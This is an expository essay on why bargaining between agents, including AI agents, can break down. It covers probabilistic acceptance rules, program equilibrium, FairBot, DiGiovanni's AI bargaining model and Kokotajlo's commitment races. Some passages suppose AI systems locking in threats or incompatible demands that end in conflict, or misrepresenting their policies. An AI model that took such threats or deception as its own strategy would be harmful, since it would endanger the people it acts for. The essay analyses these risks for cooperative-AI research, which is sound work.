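In Fearon's dispute over $100, war was worth $30 to each state. If B considers $50 fair and A demands $60, B should accept with a probability just under 20/30, or two-thirds. If war left A with nothing, a probability just under five-sixths would be enough. If a breakdown would be a disaster for A, even a tiny chance of refusal can make an unfair demand unprofitable.

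### When the lottery says no

Suppose A offers 4 and B's lottery comes up "refuse". To obey it, B has to give up 4 units, even though refusing can no longer change A's offer. If B maximises expected utility from here on, it will ignore the lottery and accept.

The policy can still be the best one for B to choose before A makes its offer, because it may affect what A offers. But this requires A to expect B to follow it. B could make the policy credible by binding itself in advance, or by building a reputation if the two will meet again. Some decision theorists argue that a rational agent should follow the best policy even if nothing binds it, but A would still have to believe that B will do so.

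A single reply is poor evidence of a policy. If B accepts an offer of 4, A can't tell whether B always accepts such an offer or does so only 83 percent of the time. B would like A to believe it accepts 83 percent of the time while in fact always accepting. An AI agent might be able to prove its policy by showing its code, but it would also have to prove that it hadn't picked the random number to suit itself.

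*Probabilistic Negotiation* describes how an employee at a financial technology company used the idea in a performance review. The employee told a manager that they had a 100 percent chance of staying after the top rating, 90 percent after an average rating, 70 percent after a below-average rating and 50 percent if put on an improvement plan. They received an average rating, rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die and stayed. The manager did not see the roll. The employee had offered to prove it was honest by generating the random number beforehand and giving the manager a scrambled version to check against the original later, but the manager thought this unnecessary. If both sides contribute to such a number, neither can choose the result.

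### A mediator and two refusals

Acceptance policies can lead both agents to refuse the same good deal. Suppose A and B are dividing 10 units, and each thinks a fair split gives itself 6 and the other 4. A mediator proposes 5–5 and privately asks each agent to accept or refuse. Under Yudkowsky's rule, each accepts with a probability of about 4/5, because the deal gives the other agent 5 units rather than the 4 that the accepting agent considers fair.

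If the agents randomise independently, both accept 64 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8), exactly one refuses 32 percent of the time, and both refuse 4 percent of the time. Each expects 3.2 units, although both would do better with 5–5.

Two agents normally need a reason beyond a deal's payoffs to both reject it, and here the reason would be that their ideas of fairness affect what the mediator proposes. Suppose the mediator always picks the midpoint between the two divisions that the agents call fair. If A claimed that its fair share was 8 instead of 6, the proposal would shift from 5–5 to 6–4. B's policy removes the benefit of exaggerating, because B would accept 6–4 with a probability of only about 4/6, so A would still expect no more than 4. If the mediator would propose 5–5 whatever the agents believed, refusing would waste units without deterring anything.

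The 64 percent chance of a deal is also lower than either agent needs it to be. Each wants to hold the other's expected payoff to 4, which an 80 percent chance would do, but each chose its policy as if the other would always accept. If each allows for the other's refusals, both can accept with probability √0.8, or about 0.89, which raises the chance of a deal to 80 percent. Alternatively, both can use the same random draw, so that they accept together 80 percent of the time and refuse together otherwise.

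| How the agents randomise | Deal | One refuses | Both refuse | Each expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently, each with probability 0.80 | 64% | 32% | 4% | 3.2 |
| Independently, each with probability 0.89 | 80% | 19% | 1% | 4.0 |
| One shared draw | 80% | 0% | 20% | 4.0 |

The shared draw produces the most double refusals, but it leaves the agents no worse off than the second method because their payoffs depend only on how often they reach a deal. They would do just as well if A always accepted and B did all the refusing, provided both knew about this arrangement. If each wrongly assumed that the other was doing the refusing, both would always accept, and they would again gain by exaggerating their claims.

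The chance of a deal depends on how much the agents disagree. If each thought that 5.5 units was its fair share and randomised independently, they would still reach a deal 81 percent of the time. If each thought its fair share was 8 units, they would reach one only 16 percent of the time.

### Settling for a deal that is worse for both

The agents could always accept a worse deal instead of sometimes refusing a good one. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky (2013) explains this idea with four rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The totals are (12, 12) if both always cooperate and (8, 8) if both always defect. The players can read each other's code, so they can make binding agreements.

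Suppose the second player will cooperate in only three rounds and demands that the first cooperate in all four, for totals of (9, 14). The first player would still get more than 8 by agreeing, but Yudkowsky thinks it should refuse, because otherwise every opponent that could read its code would make the same demand.

But the players may honestly disagree about what is fair. Suppose the first thinks that (12, 12) is fair and the second thinks that (11, 13) is. If the first accepted (11, 13), it would reward others for adopting convenient ideas of fairness. Yudkowsky suggests that it could accept something like (10, 11) instead. The second player then gets 11, less than the 12 it would have had under the first player's idea of fairness, so it gains nothing by disagreeing. The first player gets 10, less than the 11 it would have had under the second player's idea, but both still do better than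 8.

More generally, each player prepares a list of outcomes that starts with the one it considers fair and gets worse for both players at each step. Yudkowsky's example is (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98), and so on, where the first number is the payoff of the player making the list. The players look for an outcome that both can accept, and both defect if their ideas of fairness differ too much.

A comment on the post proposed an early version of the lottery. The first player could accept (11, 13) with probability 80 percent and otherwise defect throughout. The second player would then expect 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12, the same as under (12, 12), while the first would expect 10.4. The later rule slightly lowers the probability of accepting, so the second player expects a little less than 12 and prefers (12, 12) instead of being indifferent.

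Stuart Armstrong suggested a different solution in the comments. Each player names an outcome that it considers fair, then gets what the *other* player thinks it deserves. In the example, the first player gets 11 and the second gets 12, which is better for both than (10, 11). In the mediator example, two units would go to waste, and each agent would get 4 units for certain, the same as its expected payoff from the lottery with an 80 percent chance of a deal.

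A player in Armstrong's scheme neither gains nor loses by exaggerating, because its claim affects only what the other player gets. Another commenter imagined "pirates", agents that choose whatever is worst for the other side when their own payoff is the same either way. A player could also threaten to make a stingy claim, since doing so wouldn't lower its own payoff, and Armstrong acknowledged that his scheme left room for blackmail. In Yudkowsky's version, a player that makes a more selfish claim gets slightly less, which discourages pirates but wastes a little more. Several commenters concluded that agents with reliable knowledge of each other's code could make this penalty very small and come close to Armstrong's result.

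The agents cannot eliminate the waste altogether. Suppose a procedure divides 10 units between two agents based on their claims about fairness. If A can never gain by exaggerating, A's share must not depend on A's claim, and the same holds for B. If the procedure also always distributes all 10 units, A's share is 10 minus B's share, so it can't depend on B's claim either. Any procedure that meets both requirements must therefore ignore the claims. One such procedure is to always split equally, but it works only if the agents already accept it.

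### Garrabrant's formal version

*Cooperative Oracles* (Garrabrant, 2017) extends Yudkowsky's proposal to any number of players. Each player chooses a probability for each of its possible actions. Each also has a "fair set" of all the outcomes in which it doesn't consider itself exploited. The procedure selects an outcome that is Pareto-efficient among those in every player's fair set.

The players' fair sets might not overlap, so Garrabrant restricts them. Whatever the others do, a player must have at least one response that keeps it from being exploited. Any mixture of two such responses must also be acceptable, and the acceptable responses must not change abruptly when the others change their behaviour slightly. Under these conditions, Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which Nash used to prove that equilibria exist, guarantees that at least one outcome is in every player's fair set. Garrabrant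 then takes the shared outcomes that are best for the first player, keeps those that are best for the second, and so on, which leaves an efficient outcome.

In one of his examples, two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma each think that they should cooperate 90 percent of the time while the other always cooperates. This would give 1.1 to the player making the claim and 0.8 to the other. Each is willing to accept less than 1.1, but for every unit it gives up, it wants the other to get 0.1 less than 0.8. If both end up with the same payoff u, then

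u = 0.8 − 0.1 × (1.1 − u)

which gives u ≈ 0.77. Full cooperation would have given each player 1, and Armstrong's scheme would have given each 0.8. The last 0.03 is the price of making selfish claims costly.

The procedure doesn't always determine a single outcome. In another example, one player objects only to getting less than its opponent, while the other always cooperates and objects to nothing. Many efficient outcomes are acceptable to both, ranging from mutual cooperation to complete exploitation of the player that always cooperates. Garrabrant allows the procedure to choose any of them. The agents would still have to agree on how to choose, and they have opposite preferences.

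### What if the proposer does not adapt?

Yudkowsky's rule deters unfair offers only if proposers predict that B will follow it and adjust their offers. Against a proposer that will offer 4 no matter what, B expects 3.33 units by following the rule and gets 4 by always accepting. Suppose some proposers always offer 4, while the rest predict B's policy and make the offer that is best for them.

| B's policy | From a proposer that adapts | From one that always offers 4 |
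|---|---|---|
| Accept any positive offer | 1 | 4 |
| Accept 4 or more | 4 | 4 |
| Accept 5 or more | 5 | 0 |
| Yudkowsky's rule | 5 | 3.33 |

In this table, Yudkowsky's rule never does worse than the strict threshold of 5, and it does better than accepting everything if more than one proposer in seven adapts. But if B would otherwise accept offers of 4 or more, at least two in five must adapt before the rule is worth using. Whether it is rational to decide by lottery therefore depends on what share of proposers adapt.

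Adapting is also harder if proposers can't tell which policy they face. Suppose 10 percent of responders accept anything, while the rest accept an offer of 4 with probability 0.82. A proposer that offers 4 expects 6 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.82), or about 5.03, slightly more than the 5 it gets from a fair offer. One participant in the discussion of Yudkowsky's post argued that the penalty must be steep enough that a few exploitable agents don't make unfair demands profitable in general. But a steeper penalty wastes more when the disagreement is honest.

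A proposer might also deliberately refuse to adapt. A critic of *Probabilistic Negotiation* imagined one that had fixed its offer at 2 before it heard about the responder's policy. The responder would then be too late to change the offer by announcing its acceptance probabilities, and would have to either take 2 or risk losing it for no gain.

Defenders answer that B should accept an offer of 2 with the same probability however A came to make it. If A can foresee this, it gains nothing by locking in a low offer, because its expected payoff would be slightly less than 5. If A locks one in anyway, B still gets a deal more than half the time. A can apply the same rule if B will accept nothing below 6, by offering 6 with a probability just under 5/6 and otherwise making an offer that B will refuse. B then expects slightly less than 5 and would have done better to accept an equal split.

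This reply assumes that A fixed its offer with B's policy in mind. A might instead have reasoned that most responders will accept 2 once they see that the offer can't be changed. B ignores A's commitment so as not to be exploited, and A can have the same reason to ignore B's policy. Yudkowsky's rule limits the losses when both do this, but it gives no reason why one side should adapt to the other. Some of its defenders expect all sufficiently capable agents to adopt the same policy, which is a much stronger claim than saying that the policy works against agents that adapt to it.

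### Unknown payoffs and rival standards

To choose the right probability, B must know how much an offer is worth to A and how much A would get without a deal. Suppose B wrongly believes that war is worth nothing to A in the $100 dispute and accepts a demand for $60 with probability 5/6. A then expects (5/6) × $60 + (1/6) × $30 = $55, which is more than its fair share of $50. A would therefore like B to underestimate what A would get without a deal. A might also exaggerate its costs to make its share of a deal look smaller. So although the rule removes a reason to lie about what is fair, it adds a reason to lie about the payoffs.

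If B doesn't know A's payoffs, it can refuse more often to be safe, but then more negotiations break down. B must also be able to see clearly what A has done. *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky, 2022) studies a party that claims some resources and another that sees the claim imperfectly before accepting or contesting it. Conflict sometimes occurs even though both know each other's preferences, and it is more likely when the responder sees the claim less accurately. If the two meet repeatedly, they can deter aggressive claims as long as both see the same signal, but deterrence may be impossible if only the responder sees it.

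Even perfect information about payoffs does not determine what is fair. The formula can enforce any standard of fairness, including a very greedy one. A responder that thought its fair share was 9 could use it to accept an equal split with a probability just under 1/5, and a proposer that adapted to this policy would offer 9 and keep 1. Yudkowsky acknowledged this gap and asked readers to assume a "magical" solution that identifies the fair outcome. Part of the difficulty is that utility has no natural unit. Doubling all of A's utilities changes none of A's choices, so "give both the same utility" has no definite meaning until someone chooses a way to compare the two. Once B has a fair outcome in mind, the acceptance probability does not depend on the unit, since (f − d)/(k − d) stays the same when A's utilities are rescaled.

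Reasonable standards of fairness can also differ widely. In the concert game of Stastny and colleagues, suppose the first player thinks that Bach (4, 1) is fair and the second thinks that Stravinsky (2, 2) is. If the first proposes Bach, the second accepts with a probability just under 2/4. If the second proposes Stravinsky, the first accepts with a probability just under 1/2. Either way, they fail to reach a deal about half the time because they sincerely disagree about what is fair.

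Defenders of the lottery can reply that the agents would have missed the deal every time under strict refusal. The agents could also talk before using the lottery, and the prospect of losing half the gains would give both a reason to look for a common standard. But if an agent compromises by lowering its idea of its fair share whenever others refuse its proposals, it gives them a reason to refuse more often.

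### Why an agent might decline the procedure

A procedure that makes a clash less harmful can also encourage larger demands. Suppose A plans to demand 7 of the 10 units. B will demand either 3 or 5, and thinks there is a 60 percent chance that A will demand 7 and a 40 percent chance that A will demand 5. If a clash leaves both with nothing, B expects 3 units from demanding 3 and 2 from demanding 5 (0.4 × 5). B therefore demands 3, and A gets 7.

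Now suppose both agree to use Armstrong's scheme whenever their demands clash. If B demands 5 and A demands 7, each gets what the other's demand leaves, so B gets 3 units and A gets 5. B now expects 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8 from demanding 5, so it no longer backs down, and A gets 5 units instead of 7. If A can foresee this, it will refuse to take part, even though the scheme would be better for both agents in any actual clash. Yudkowsky's descending lists have the same weakness, since they too replace a complete breakdown with a milder outcome.

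If A refuses the procedure, it is gambling that B will back down. A gets 7 if B does and nothing if B doesn't, so refusing is worthwhile only if A is more than 5/7 (about 71 percent) sure that B will back down. Many agents would not be that confident, and they would need to be even more confident if a breakdown were worse than getting nothing. But if A and B are both confident enough, both will decline the procedure and demand 7.

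To reassure A, B could promise to demand no more with the procedure than it would have demanded without it. The promise is difficult to verify, because A would have to know what B would have done in a negotiation that never took place. Researchers who study safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how all parties bargain that leave none of them worse off, try to find conditions under which agents would accept such a procedure.

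## Why does reading each other's code not guarantee a deal?

Several of the remedies so far work only if one agent can convince another of how it will act. For example, a responder that accepts offers by lottery has to show that it will obey the lottery. AI agents might do this by revealing their code. Game theorists study an idealised version of this in program games, where each player submits a program that can read the other's program before acting. Such programs solve the Prisoner's Dilemma, but they do not solve bargaining problems, because each player still has to choose a program without knowing the other's choice.

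### Cooperating with a copy

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, starts from a basic principle of computing, that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. In his example, two programmers each decide whether to let the other use their disk space. Each would like to use the other's space without sharing their own, so they face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose both submit this program:

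*If the other player's program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

The programs match, so both cooperate, and each player gets 2 under the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used earlier. If one player submits a different program, the other's program finds a mismatch and defects, so the deviating player gets at most 1. Neither can gain by changing its program, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium of the program game. The players cooperate even though they meet only once and no court enforces the arrangement.

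Tennenholtz proves a similar result for every game with a finite number of strategies. A player's threat point is the most it can get when the others try to minimize its payoff. If some set of strategies gives every player at least its threat point, the players can reach that outcome in an equilibrium of the program game. They all submit the same program text. Each program plays its player's part of the outcome if all the texts match, and punishes any player whose text differs.

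In the ten-unit game, each player can hold the other to nothing by demanding all 10 units, so both threat points are zero. The result therefore covers every division into whole units, including 7–3, 5–5 and 3–7, and even the outcome in which both get nothing. Reading code helps in the Prisoner's Dilemma because it adds equilibria and the players there needed a new one, but the ten-unit game already had too many equilibria.

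Suppose A submits the text for 7–3 and B submits the text for 3–7. Both divisions are equilibria, and both programs work as intended. But each program detects that the other's text differs from its own and punishes the mismatch by demanding all 10 units, so both agents get nothing.

### Cooperating by proof

Even in the Prisoner's Dilemma, programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves reject programs that differ only in wording. The simplest disclosure devices have the same drawback. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) warn in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* that a population of such programs would resemble a war between incompatible cliques.

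Programs that simulate each other may run forever, so Barasz and colleagues use mathematical proof instead. Their program FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise.

It isn't obvious what two FairBots will do, since each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. The answer comes from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. If a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S. Let S be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.

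1. If S is provable, each FairBot can find a proof that the other cooperates.
2. Each FairBot then cooperates, because that is what its code tells it to do. So if S is provable, S is true.
3. The formal system can verify steps 1 and 2 by examining the code. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove S.
4. Both FairBots find the proof and cooperate.

The argument depends on what the programs do, so it works even if they are written in different programming languages. FairBot also never cooperates with a program that defects against it, provided the formal system proves only true statements. It does cooperate with programs that would cooperate with anyone, which Barasz and colleagues consider a waste. Their PrudentBot cooperates only if it can also prove that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but defects against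 programs that always cooperate.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer return to simulation in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, which studies programs that run their opponents' code. They point out that such programs respond the same way to any two opponents that behave identically.

These methods help programs recognise a willing partner, but the partners must still be aiming for the same outcome. Suppose A's program demands 7 if it can prove that B will demand 3, and otherwise demands 10. B's program does the same with the roles reversed. Neither program ever demands 3, so neither can find the proof it needs, and both demand 10.

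Conditional commitments can solve problems of trust, but agents may still disagree about which efficient outcome to aim for (DiGiovanni 2023, *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*).

### The Scheduling Game

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) illustrates the problem with two people who ask their AI assistants to arrange a meeting. The meeting takes place only if both assistants choose the same time slot. The first number in each pair is the payoff to assistant 1's side.

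| | Assistant 2 picks slot 1 | Assistant 2 picks slot 2 | Assistant 2 picks slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assistant 1 picks slot 1** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Assistant 1 picks slot 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Assistant 1 picks slot 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each side prefers the slot that bears its own number, but would rather meet at any time than not at all. Each submits a program that can read the other's. Three programs matter here:

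- **Hold out.** Always pick your own slot.
- **Adapt.** Pick the other side's slot if its program is "hold out". Otherwise, pick your own.
- **Yield.** Always pick the other side's slot.

"Adapt" looks like a sensible way to use the ability to read code, because it gives way only to a program that never will and takes the better slot from a program that always yields. The table shows what assistant 1's side gets from each pairing.

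| Side 1 submits | Side 2 holds out | Side 2 adapts | Side 2 yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold out | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Adapt | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Yield | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose side 1 thinks that side 2 will adapt with probability q and hold out with probability 1 − q. Holding out is worth 3q, since it gets 3 from a program that adapts and nothing from one that holds out. Yielding is worth 1 in either case. Holding out is therefore better if

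3q > 1, so q > 1/3

Writing a cleverer program does not avoid this choice. "Adapt" gives up its slot only to the exact program "hold out", so side 1 can get 3 only by submitting "hold out", which ignores the code it reads. Any program that could react to side 2's code would get at most 1, whether side 2 submits "adapt" or "hold out".

If side 2 has the mirror image of these beliefs, it also holds out. Assistant 1 picks slot 1, assistant 2 picks slot 2, and both sides get nothing. This can happen even if neither side is very optimistic. If q is 0.4, each side thinks it will probably end up with no meeting, but holding out is still worth 1.2 on average, compared with 1 for yielding.

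The beliefs are not absurd either. "Adapt" is the best program to submit if you expect the other side to hold out or yield, because it gets the highest possible payoff against both. Side 1 may reasonably suspect that side 2 has reasoned this far, in which case side 1 should hold out. The clash happens because each side thinks one step further than it expects the other to.

### When each choice is best given its owner's beliefs

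Two programs that hold out are not a Nash equilibrium. If side 1 had known what side 2 would submit, it would have yielded and received 1. DiGiovanni and colleagues instead describe the outcome as a subjective equilibrium. This is a set of programs and beliefs in which each program maximises its owner's expected utility, given what the owner believes about the other program:

player i's program maximises the average of Uᵢ(pᵢ, pⱼ), weighted by player i's beliefs about pⱼ

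Here pᵢ and pⱼ are the two programs and Uᵢ is player i's payoff. Unlike in a Nash equilibrium, these beliefs can be wrong.

The concept suits program games because owners choose their programs before the programs run. Each program can read the other's code perfectly when it runs, but the owners chose without this information, so reading the code cannot correct the owners' mistakes. They also have no earlier rounds of the same game to learn from.

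Subjective equilibrium is a weak standard because a suitable belief can justify many different programs. It therefore shows that two agents could miss a deal without miscalculating, but not how often they would. The frequency depends on which beliefs capable agents would actually hold.

### Choosing when to look

In a program game, both players must submit their programs at the same time. Real agents might do better by waiting to see what the other does. DiGiovanni (2026), in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, drops this rule and lets agents decide when to commit and what to learn first. The model has two AI agents, Alice and Bob, who want the same resource. Events happen in this order:

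1. **Before bargaining.** At any moment, each agent can commit itself to limits on the program it will use, such as never accepting less than half. It can also open or close a channel that would tell it about the other's commitments, or spend the time thinking and developing new abilities.
2. **Time T.** Each agent has now committed to a single program, and each knows which program the other has chosen.
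3. **Bargaining.** The programs state their demands and what each agent will do if they fail to agree. If the demands are compatible, the agents divide the resource. Otherwise, each agent does what it said it would do, which could mean walking away or starting a conflict.

The resource could be computing power, a legal settlement or influence over the values of an AI system that the two are building together. The programs can be flexible. For example, Alice's program might demand everything if it can prove that Bob's would eventually give in, and at least half otherwise.

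The model assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that the agents have no private information, which rules out the causes of war that Fearon described. It includes only two agents, which leaves out reputation, and it ignores the choices of their developers. DiGiovanni calls these simplifications significant. But the model does not require agents to commit simultaneously or all at once, to maximise expected utility, to be able to read each other's source code, or to have accurate beliefs about each other before T.

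So Bob could wait, learn what Alice has committed to, and choose a program that fits. DiGiovanni's follow-up essay, *Taboo "equilibrium"*, explains why Bob might not want to.

### If Bob looks first

Suppose Alice has registered her program on a server that both agents trust, and Bob can read it before choosing his own. If she demands 7 of the 10 units, he can demand 3 and avoid a breakdown.

But Alice can anticipate this. Suppose she would normally demand 5, because a higher demand might clash with Bob's. If Bob has looked at her program, he was probably planning to adjust his demand to hers, so most of that risk is gone. She therefore gains by adding a clause to her program that demands 7 if Bob looked before committing. If her program can't include such a clause, she can watch the server and commit to a high demand as soon as he looks.

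Bob can now look at Alice's program and get 3, or commit to demanding 7 without looking. If he demands 7, he gets it if her program leaves him that much and gets nothing if it doesn't. The risk is worth taking if he thinks the chance of success is above 3/7, or about 43 percent. A blind demand for 5 would need a chance above 60 percent.

The answer also depends on how bad a breakdown would be. If it led to a war that Bob valued at −20, he would need to be about 85 percent confident before demanding 7. DiGiovanni says the choice depends on Bob's values, his risk tolerance and his chances in a conflict. But Alice faces the same choice, and if both commit to demanding 7 without looking, they get nothing.

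Alice's clause works only if she can tell whether Bob read her program. If she couldn't tell but thought he was likely to read it, she would have a reason to demand more whether or not he did.

Bob could also compromise by first committing to refuse anything below 5 and then looking at Alice's program to decide what to demand above that. This would protect him from her clause, but he would still be committing to his minimum blindly. If Alice had already committed to a minimum of 7, he would only learn from her program that they could no longer reach a deal.

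### If Bob's program backs down

Bob might instead choose a flexible program without looking at Alice's. His program could start by demanding 7, check whether this clashes with what Alice's program demands, and drop to 3 if it does. This appears to give him a chance at the larger share without risking a breakdown.

Alice can reply in much the same way, by having her program check whether Bob's backs down after a clash and demand 7 if it does. She risks nothing by doing this, because Bob's program will give way. Bob then gets 3, and if he expects this, he may prefer a program that never backs down.

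In the Scheduling Game, "Adapt" reads the other program and gives way when it would otherwise clash with "hold out", so the other player benefits from holding out. Reading code makes this problem worse in one respect, because Alice can see how much Bob's program will concede and demand exactly that much. If she couldn't read his program, she would have to guess.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* describes a training method with a related limitation. A language model repeatedly rewrites its agent's code to respond best to the other agents' code, which is held fixed during each rewrite. The method worked well in several standard coordination games. But in a bargaining problem, the agent that rewrites its code to suit the other's gives way, so each side would prefer the other to do the rewriting.

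The problem comes from backing down in the other side's favour, which not all flexible programs do. Renegotiation programs avoid this particular problem because they look for an improvement after a clash only if the other program has not raised its demand to exploit them.

DiGiovanni does not conclude that breakdowns are inevitable, or that rational agents must risk one. The claim is only that neither looking first nor backing down guarantees a deal, because an agent that does either can expect worse terms. (The essay also considers whether two agents with similar ways of reasoning would choose compatible programs without communicating.)

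This also weakens the usual reason for predicting a Nash equilibrium, that intelligent players will learn or work out what the others will do. Here each agent may be better off committing before it finds out. Its ignorance is partly a choice, and a more intelligent agent would not necessarily choose differently.

### The value of being out of reach

Schelling noticed in 1956 that ignorance can be an advantage in bargaining. When two people bargain by sending binding letters, the one who cannot receive mail may do better, provided the other knows this. A commitment they never hear about cannot deter them, so the other person has to give way or accept a stalemate. The unreachable person may also gain by pretending not to know that they cannot receive mail. The other may then avoid committing, for fear that the unreachable person will commit without realising the danger.

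In DiGiovanni's model, an agent can discourage another from committing to a high demand by closing its own information channel. Suppose Alice wants to use a sophisticated program but can't yet commit to it credibly. In the meantime, Bob might commit to a high demand, hoping that she will learn of it and adjust. If he knows she has closed her channel, he has less reason to commit, because his commitment can't influence her. But DiGiovanni notes that closing the channel is risky, since Bob might close his too.

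Schelling also described how a negotiator can gain by sending a representative with instructions that nobody can change in time. A company's board might authorise its agent to pay at most $16,000, then not meet again for months. An AI agent with fixed code could serve the same purpose. But both sides can use this tactic, and Schelling warned that all such tactics risk creating a position the other side cannot accept.

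Some commitments can be undone. The house buyer in Schelling's example had bet $5,000 that he would not pay more than $16,000. The seller could offer the person who took the bet a small sum to cancel it. Similarly, two AI agents with incompatible demands could still reach a deal if their owners could change the code. But each side would then have less reason to take the other's commitment seriously.

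### Commitments that might not hold

The economist Vincent Crawford turned Schelling's ideas into a formal model in 1982. As Dutta (2012) describes it in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, two bargainers announce demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each privately learns how much it would lose by backing down, then decides whether to do so. Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, summarises Crawford's main result, which is that every equilibrium involves some risk of disagreement if the probability of a large loss is small.

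A simplified example, with the ten units again, shows why weak commitments make disagreement unavoidable. Each agent can try to commit to demanding 7. The commitment holds with probability p, and otherwise the agent can freely withdraw the demand. If only one agent's commitment holds, that agent gets 7 and the other gets 3. If neither holds, they split the units equally. If both hold, they get nothing. The table gives A's expected payoff when p is 20 percent.

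| | B tries to commit | B does not try |
|---|---|---|
| A tries to commit | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| A does not try | 4.6 | 5.0 |

A and B each do better by trying, whatever the other does, so both try. They then fail to reach a deal 4 percent of the time, and each expects 4.8 units instead of the 5 it would have had if neither had tried.

With these payoffs, if p is below 40 percent, an agent whose opponent tries to commit does better by trying too, because unreliable attempts rarely clash. Above 40 percent, a clash is likely enough that an agent prefers to hold back if it expects the other to try. There are then equilibria in which only one agent tries to commit and a deal is certain.

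The game in the table is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so programs that read each other's code could solve it by agreeing not to commit. This works only because the example fixes an equal split when neither agent commits. If the agents disagreed about how to divide the units in that case, they would have a bargaining problem again.

Commitment does not always lead to breakdown. In Dutta's own version of the model, both bargainers know in advance the penalty each would face for backing down, and the penalty rises with the amount conceded. Suppose the penalty equals the amount conceded. If A plans to demand 9 of 10 units, B can demand 2.5 instead of the 1 unit that A leaves, so their demands exceed the total by 1.5.

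- If B backed down, it would get 1 unit and pay 1.5, so it prefers no deal.
- If A backs down, it gets 7.5 units and pays 1.5, so it prefers to concede.

A's greedy demand thus strengthens B's position, because it leaves B with too little to gain from conceding. For this reason, extreme divisions cannot be equilibria. With these penalties for conceding, each agent's share must lie between about 3.3 and 6.7 units. If the penalty is instead ten units for each unit conceded, the range shrinks to about 4.8 to 5.2.

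Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, extends this to negotiations with many rounds. In the equilibria he studies, the bargainers also always divide everything, though sometimes after a delay. They agree immediately if they would never follow a plan that both would want to renegotiate.

These results show that the power to commit is not enough to cause a breakdown. But they apply to bargainers who know each other's costs, correctly predict each other's demands and can still back down after a clash. An agent that has locked in its program without reading the other's may be unable to back down, and it may be wrong about the other's demand.

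### Racing to commit

If a commitment influences only agents that learn of it before making their own, each agent has a reason to commit early. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that this could lead to disaster. His argument concerns agents that care only about the future consequences of their actions. Such an agent will threaten others if it expects them to give in, and it will give in to credible threats itself. Whoever commits first can therefore control much of what the other does.

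An agent loses the race to commit first if it learns of the other's commitment, or predicts it, before making its own. It can therefore lose to a commitment the other has not yet made. Thinking carefully about the other agent can be a disadvantage, so Kokotajlo fears that agents will commit before they have thought enough.

Negotiations can break down when each agent commits without knowing of the other's commitment. If one agent clearly wins the race to commit first, the other gives way. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each decide early on to punish anyone who makes bullying demands. One counts any demand beyond the Nash solution as bullying. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have hoped to get. Because their standards differ, they go to war when they meet years later.

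The two standards can differ considerably. Suppose a joint project could give A 5 units and B 10, but every further unit for A reduces B's share by 2, so A could get at most 10. Without a deal, both get nothing. The Nash solution gives A 5 and B 10, the division with the largest product of gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each about 6.7, or two-thirds of its maximum. If A has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, no division will satisfy both. Each agent chose its standard to resist exploitation, and neither standard is obviously unreasonable.

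One objection is that an intelligent agent would foresee this outcome and choose a better commitment. Kokotajlo replies that agents have a reason to learn more before they act, but they are also under pressure to commit early. They would all benefit if everyone waited, yet each gains by committing a little sooner.

Another objection is that threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people today. Kokotajlo answers that AI systems could make drastic commitments just by changing their code, could make those commitments more credible, and might care less about their reputations. He also considers the possibility that any system that falls for the argument "commit now, before the others do" would be too foolish to be dangerous, but says only that we should not count on it.

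He describes his claims as "vaguely stated and weakly held" and is not certain the problem is big. DiGiovanni finds the idea of a race useful in some contexts but does not rely on it. In the argument about Alice and Bob, Bob might choose not to look even with unlimited time, because looking would change what Alice demands.

Agents can also fail to reach a deal when they share the same idea of fairness. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) describes two AI systems that can each create a successor that must demand 60 percent of a disputed resource. Each system needs some time to verify what the other has done. Suppose verification takes an hour. If one system locks in its successor at noon and the other does so at half past twelve, neither can have verified the other's commitment before making its own, and the demands add up to 120 percent of the resource.

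The systems could try to prevent this by making their commitments revocable, so that each successor demands 60 percent unless it verifies that the other has made an incompatible demand. But each system might reason that the other would exploit a revocable commitment by demanding more, and so keep its own unconditional. Faster verification would leave less time for both systems to commit before either sees the other's commitment, but it would not help if a system had deliberately chosen not to look at what the other had done.

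## Would more capable agents foresee each other's choices and agree?

The agents in these examples reason carefully, yet some lose everything in a breakdown that either side could have prevented by demanding less. A reader might reasonably suspect that they aren't capable enough. A breakdown destroys value that the agents could have shared, so an agent whose reasoning often leads to breakdowns has good reason to change how it reasons. A more capable agent should notice this sooner and find more ways to avoid breakdowns.

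One can believe that more capable agents would agree without knowing how they would do it. Mutual defection looked like the only rational outcome of a Prisoner's Dilemma played once, until theorists found that programs that can read each other's code could cooperate. Systems far more intelligent than people might find a similar solution to bargaining problems. Yudkowsky thinks that commitment races happen only between agents that respond foolishly to an opponent that seems committed, although he admits he can't derive the right response from first principles.

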